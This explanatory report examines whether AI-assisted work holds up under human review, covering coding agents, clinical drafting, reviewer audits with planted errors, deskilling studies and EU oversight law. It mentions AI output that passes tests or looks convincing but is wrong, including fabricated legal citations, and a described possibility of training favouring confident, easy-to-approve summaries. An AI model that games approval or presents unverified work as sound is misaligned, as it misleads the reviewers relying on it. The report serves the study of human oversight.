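Saving time counts only if the finished work is as good as before, and automated tests can overstate its quality. To measure by how much, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and weren't told who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score.

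Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests would not have gone into the project. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the original problem. A company that counted passing tests would have overestimated the agents' success by about 24 percentage points.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. The rejected changes may therefore have been quick to fix, but the published results don't show how long fixes would have taken. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

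More recent agents still fall short of maintainers' standards on harder tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes against criteria that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other changes earn a weighted score. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. An acceptable change can still lose points, so these scores are not the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

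Many of the criteria cover things the instruction doesn't mention. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. A reviewer who checks only whether the reported bug is gone would accept an incomplete fix.

Expert approval doesn't prove that work is correct. Cognition often found overlooked edge cases in code that the projects had accepted, and in one case an agent found a security hole.

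### Drafts for doctors

Hospitals have measured whether AI drafts save time in ordinary use, and for short messages they have saved little or none. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 10,679 replies to patients by 122 physicians in San Diego. The researchers randomly assigned 25 physicians to get access to AI drafts immediately and 27 to get it three weeks later. The other 70, who had not volunteered, worked without drafts.

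Reading time rose by 21.8% with the drafts, since physicians had two texts to read. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. Before the trial, the volunteers typically read for about 26 seconds and wrote for about 70. At that pace, the drafts added about six seconds of reading and saved about four of writing.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 replies. It found the same tradeoff between time spent writing and time taken to begin. Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page, but they took 53 seconds to begin instead of 34. Total times were 153 and 157 seconds respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians chose when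 to use a draft, so they may also have picked the easier messages.

The same study shows that usage figures can be misleading. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they discarded nearly all of it. Only 227 of the 919 replies (25%) kept a meaningful part of the draft.

Staff also spend time reading drafts they don't use. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages, in which staff used the AI draft 19.4% of the time one appeared. Replies based on a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch. If each used draft saves 24 seconds, the saving disappears once staff spend about six seconds on each draft they don't use (0.194 × 24 / 0.806). The hospital could offer drafts only for the kinds of messages where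 staff tend to use them.

AI drafts can make clinicians' work feel lighter even when they don't save time. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes a five-week pilot in which drafts did not change reply times, but clinicians' workload scores fell from 61 to 47. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI replies, found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. A hospital might reasonably pay for that relief, but it should find out whether the work feels lighter because writing is easier or because people have stopped checking the drafts.

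Editing AI drafts may save more time on longer documents. In a small randomized trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 physicians write a discharge summary and a shorter referral letter for each of six invented patients. With AI drafts, the summaries took about 59 seconds less and the letters about 53 seconds more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two differences nearly cancel out when combined, so reporting only the total time would have hidden them.

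In the Kyoto trial, specialists also rated the documents' quality without knowing how each had been made. They rated the edited drafts higher in most respects than documents physicians had written alone. The unedited drafts were the fastest to produce but had the lowest quality, so editing was worth doing even where it saved no time.

The clearest time saving came from patient leaflets about jaw disorders. According to *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 5.1 minutes to review an AI draft and 18.5 minutes to rewrite a leaflet themselves. Reviewing took 28% as long as rewriting, whereas reading a draft reply to a patient takes a large part of the time needed to write one.

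*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that included editing time and found a significant reduction overall. Sixteen reported a saving, and the other studied patient messages. But the results varied greatly, and their pattern suggests that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

### People with AI against the better of the two

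Comparing people who use AI with people working alone doesn't show whether the AI would do better by itself. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

The losses came from decision tasks, such as judging whether a review was fake. Content creation tasks showed an average gain, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the results. Adding the AI usually helped when people outperformed it to begin with. When the AI was better, a person could improve on it only by knowing when to overrule it, and people tended to make its results worse.

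This result is dated. Most of the experiments predate capable language models, and in many of them the AI gave a single recommendation, whereas an agent produces a whole piece of work. The later reviews of clinical notes and patient messages cover only whether drafts save time, so they can't show whether the losses persist. A company can check this in its own trial by keeping the agent's unedited drafts and having someone grade them alongside the edited ones, as the Kyoto researchers did.

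### How much the user's expertise matters

Results also depend on who directs and corrects the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task. An accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

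Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. The figures below are adjusted for differences in task type and value, month, subject and the user's broad occupation.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
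| Gave up without any code, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a reviewer needs a working knowledge of the subject but not mastery. Working in software mattered less, since people in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

The comparison is partly circular because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and a session going badly could make anyone look like a novice. Verified success is also a weaker standard than it sounds, since METR's maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed tests. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

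### Planting 40 errors in a month's work

Nearly all of these studies measured time, edits or approval. A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

Take an accounting firm whose agent fills in payment sheets for 20 clients. Each sheet has 80 rows, so the firm handles 1,600 rows a month. The audit has five steps:

1. Someone who won't review the sheets picks 40 rows, two on each sheet, and confirms against the suppliers' documents that they are correct. Otherwise a planted error might replace a real one.
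2. That person puts one error in each row, copying the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Some should be omissions, such as an overlooked credit note.
3. The software stores the correct values and restores them before any payment goes out.
4. The reviewers work as usual. They know that the firm runs audits, but not when.
5. The firm counts a planted error as caught only if the reviewer entered the right value. It also counts the real errors they corrected.

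The calculation assumes that reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones:

detection rate = planted errors caught / planted errors

real errors missed = real errors corrected × (1 − detection rate) / detection rate

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 40 planted errors and correct 75 real ones. The detection rate is 75%, and they have probably missed 75 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 25 real errors. That is a residual error rate of 25 / 1,600, or about 1.6%.

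The estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 planted errors. The table gives 95% ranges from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. Every row assumes that the reviewers corrected 75 real errors.

| Planted errors caught | Detection rate | Real errors missed | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 50% (35–65%) | 75 (41–138) | 4.7% (2.5–8.6%) |
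| 30 of 40 | 75% (60–86%) | 25 (12–50) | 1.6% (0.8–3.2%) |
| 36 of 40 | 90% (77–96%) | 8 (3–22) | 0.5% (0.2–1.4%) |
| 40 of 40 | 100% (91–100%) | 0 (0–7) | 0% (0–0.5%) |

Reviewers who catch every planted error could still have missed seven real ones. The true ranges are slightly wider, because chance also affects how many real errors the reviewers find. If the audit were repeated for four months and reviewers caught 120 of 160 planted errors, the range for the detection rate would narrow to 68–81%, provided their performance stayed the same.

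The larger risk is that the planted errors don't resemble the real ones. Suppose half of the 40 were visible mistakes, of which the reviewers caught 19 (95%), and half were omissions, of which they caught 11 (55%). If 38 of the 75 real errors they corrected were visible mistakes and 37 were omissions, they probably missed 2 visible mistakes and 30 omissions. The estimate of missed errors rises from 25 to 32, and nearly all of them are omissions, so the firm should show its reviewers the suppliers' unused documents.

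Planting errors also raises the error rate, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. In this example, the share of faulty rows rises from about 6% to 9%. But if the agent made only eight real errors a month, planting 40 more would make errors six times as frequent. In that case, the firm should plant a few each month and combine the results over a year.

The firm can avoid both problems with a second check, in which an experienced accountant reworks 200 randomly chosen approved rows from the original documents. At two minutes a row, this takes nearly seven hours. If the accountant finds three errors, the estimated residual rate is 1.5%, with a range of 0.5% to 4.3%. This method needs no planted errors, but it doesn't count errors that the accountant misses.

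The firm should do the same with sheets that people filled in by hand. Suppose those sheets have a residual error rate of 0.2%, or about 3 errors in 1,600 rows, and a randomized comparison shows that the agent saves 40 hours a month, worth 2,000 euros. The agent's sheets contain about 22 more errors, so the agent pays off only if a missed error costs less than about 90 euros on average. Given the uncertainty in the audit, the break-even cost could be anywhere from about 40 to 220 euros. If a typical missed error costs 300 euros, the firm loses money even at the top of that range.

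## Keeping reviewers skilled and responsible

An audit with planted errors measures how well reviewers catch errors now. A year later they may catch fewer, either because they no longer do the work themselves or because someone else bears the consequences of the errors they miss.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more an automated system does, the less the person supervising it practices the work and the less they know about what is going on. That person still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill matters most. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need help, may require the most spending on training.

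An accountant who fills in payment sheets by hand handles every supplier's credit notes. Once an agent does this job, the accountant corrects only the credit notes it gets wrong. If the agent makes one such mistake a year, the accountant gets to practice only once a year, when a real payment depends on it.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, reviewers gradually lose skill in the underlying task. They also lose track of what the agent is doing and why while it runs (a loss of situation awareness), because approving steps takes less thought than performing them.

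Poor reviewing could also make the agent worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired accountant approves the sheet with 7,450 euros in it, the approval counts as evidence of good work. Further training may then favor whatever made the sheet easy to approve, such as a short and confident summary. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

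They also answer the objection that users will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to think reviewing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that reviewers get worse over time.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centers used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without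 AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

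The study can't show that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The centers also became much busier, and hurried doctors may find less. The analysis covers 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have been less attentive on days without it rather than less skilled. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

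In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
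| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of 4.4 points almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. This study also lacked a comparison group, and some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

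A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single center for three years and found that their performance in examinations without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, notes that doctors who already found many growths improved, but also that the research team included the software's developers.

Together, the three studies don't establish that experienced doctors lose skill. Their findings also may not apply to agents, because a doctor using AI still steers the camera and inspects the whole bowel, whereas an accountant using an agent may stop filling in payment sheets altogether.

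### Learning a task with AI help

The evidence of harm is stronger for people learning something new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those given AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate results but made later unaided work worse. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

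Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who used it to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In all these experiments, participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may simply have asked for explanations more often.

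People can produce better work with AI but remember less of it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 people who programmed with AI and 26 who programmed without it. The AI group's code scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.69 for the other group. But in a quiz immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the other group. The group without AI worked almost twice as long on one task, which may explain part of the difference in recall. The quiz didn't test whether anyone could find an error in the code.

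A company can't judge a reviewer's skill from work done with the agent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. Their results with AI overstated how well they did alone in the third phase. In that phase, people who had asked the AI for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though those who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

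Tests without AI can distinguish between people who learn from AI and people who depend on it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers. Among newer programmers who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice had come to show more signs of AI use tended to perform better. Yao thinks the contest's qualifying rounds had filtered out those who let AI replace their practice. Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as fewer failed attempts, and so can't confirm who used AI or how.

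### Software that keeps reviewers thinking

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers make reviewing take some effort again. Software could let reviewers decide whether and when to see the agent's answer, so that they can still work unaided. Before an important approval, it could display a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the payment sheet, the accountant might have to name the documents that support the largest amounts.

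The software could also detect signs that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest three: review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, fewer disagreements with the agent, and fewer requests for information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. People would also change their behavior to suit the measure. If the company rewards long reviews, some accountants will leave the sheet open while they do something else.

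Few of these features have evidence behind them. Buçinca and colleagues found that making people wait for an AI's advice, or ask for it, reduced overreliance, but their experiment could not show whether either method preserves skill over months. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for more evaluation.

### Why a company might not want the check

A company may choose not to pay for review even when skilled reviewers are available. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become common. In their economic model, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because verification depends on human time and experience. Therefore, the amount of work that agents can do but people can't afford to check grows.

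For work in this gap, Catalini and colleagues say that deploying unchecked output becomes "privately rational". The company keeps the savings, while customers and others bear much of the harm.

The accounting firm with 20 clients shows how this can happen. Reviewing a sheet takes 160 minutes, which costs about 133 euros at 50 euros an hour, and catches four errors. Suppose each error would cost 300 euros, of which the client bears 270 and the firm 30. The review prevents 1,200 euros in losses, but the firm would have borne only 120. The firm therefore saves a net 13 euros per sheet by skipping the review, while its clients lose 1,080. The conflict resembles the one Huang and colleagues found between a worker and an employer, except that here the whole firm gains.

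Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay for such losses. If the firm had to cover the full 300 euros, the review would be worth nine times its cost. They also expect some companies to compete by insuring the results of their agents' work. Having AI check AI is a cheaper alternative, but they warn that the two systems may miss the same errors.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often companies skip checks. It may understate the pressure from customers, who can leave a careless firm. But that pressure works only if customers notice the errors, and a client who overpays a supplier may never find out.

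The same model predicts a shortage of reviewers. People learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it, so a company that gives all its entry-level work to agents trains no successors for its senior staff. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* cites research that found employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs had fallen by about 16%. AI may not be the main cause everywhere, though. A 2026 Statistics Canada study found that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that AI might even speed up training if beginners use it to practice rather than to avoid practice.

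### Who pays when a reviewer signs off

The American case *Mata v. Avianca* shows that a person can sign off on work without checking it. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting court filing cited decisions that did not exist. Schwartz could not practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, but LoDuca did not check the citations.

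Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases. When the judge asked for copies, Mata's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named as authors of the false decisions. The judge held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file, but did not object to their using AI.

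The court fined both the people who signed and submitted the work and their employer. ChatGPT's developer was not a party to the case. Avianca did not ask for its legal costs and the court did not award them, so the airline's side paid for the hours spent looking for cases that did not exist.

Courts have special powers over lawyers, but in most other work, who pays for an error depends on contracts and local law. If the accountant approves the incorrect 7,450 euros, the client may have a claim against the accounting firm, and the firm may blame the accountant. That gives the accountant a reason to check, but not the time or documents to do it properly. When a company makes a reviewer sign off on 500 items a day, the reviewer is mostly there to take the blame for errors.

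### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
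- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The postponement did not change the text of Article 14.

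Most systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that keeps replacing the model behind its agent probably shouldn't count on that exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets them organize the work as they see fit. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a general limit on items per reviewer, a minimum time per item or a required detection rate. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, though, Article 14 usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

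Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules for listing what overseers must do without addressing whether they realistically can do it. An employer could train a reviewer about overreliance, provide a stop button and still assign far too many cases. It would be debatable whether that reviewer had enough "support" under Article 26.

An agent that only pays suppliers is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover it. The company does already have a weaker duty under the amended Article 4. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

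### Limits, refusals, practice and rotation

A limit on review work has to be based on how long a proper check takes. Checking the accounting firm's 1,600 rows at two minutes each takes about 53 hours a month. If nobody reviews for more than two hours a day, that is 27 days of reviewing, and one person has only about 21 working days. The firm needs a second reviewer, because one person could stay within the limit only by cutting the time per row to about 95 seconds.

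Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and sharing long reviews between several people. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which supports limiting session length, but the study did not test a limit. The two-hour figure above is an assumption. A firm could set its own limit by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in a session.

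Reviewers also need the authority to say no. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva recommends naming a responsible person who can stop the process "without penalty", since otherwise nobody will use that power. At the accounting firm, holding back a doubtful payment would not cause an accountant to miss a productivity target. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from approval. These rules are sensible, but neither source tested them. The closest support comes from a mathematical model by Huang and colleagues, in which rewards for checking led more workers to check.

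There is some experimental support for having reviewers regularly work without the automated system. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulator while they did other tasks. At first they missed many of the automation's failures. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than those who had only monitored. This shows that a short period of manual work can restore attention within an experiment, but the study didn't measure how much practice an accountant needs to keep their skill over several years.

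The accounting firm could have its reviewers fill in two of the 20 sheets by hand each month, choosing different clients each time. In the earlier example the agent saved 40 hours a month, or two hours a sheet, so this would take about four hours, a tenth of the saving. The manual sheets would also show how many errors people make without the agent, which the firm needs to know for its audit.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without assistance. The Polish centers alternated days with and without AI, and unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating did not prevent it, though the fall might have been larger without the days when AI was off. Rotation can also waste knowledge of particular clients. An accountant who has handled one client for years may know that a supplier deducts its credit notes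 before sending the invoice, which a newcomer would have to discover. The firm could keep that accountant on the client and rotate only who fills in the sheet by hand.
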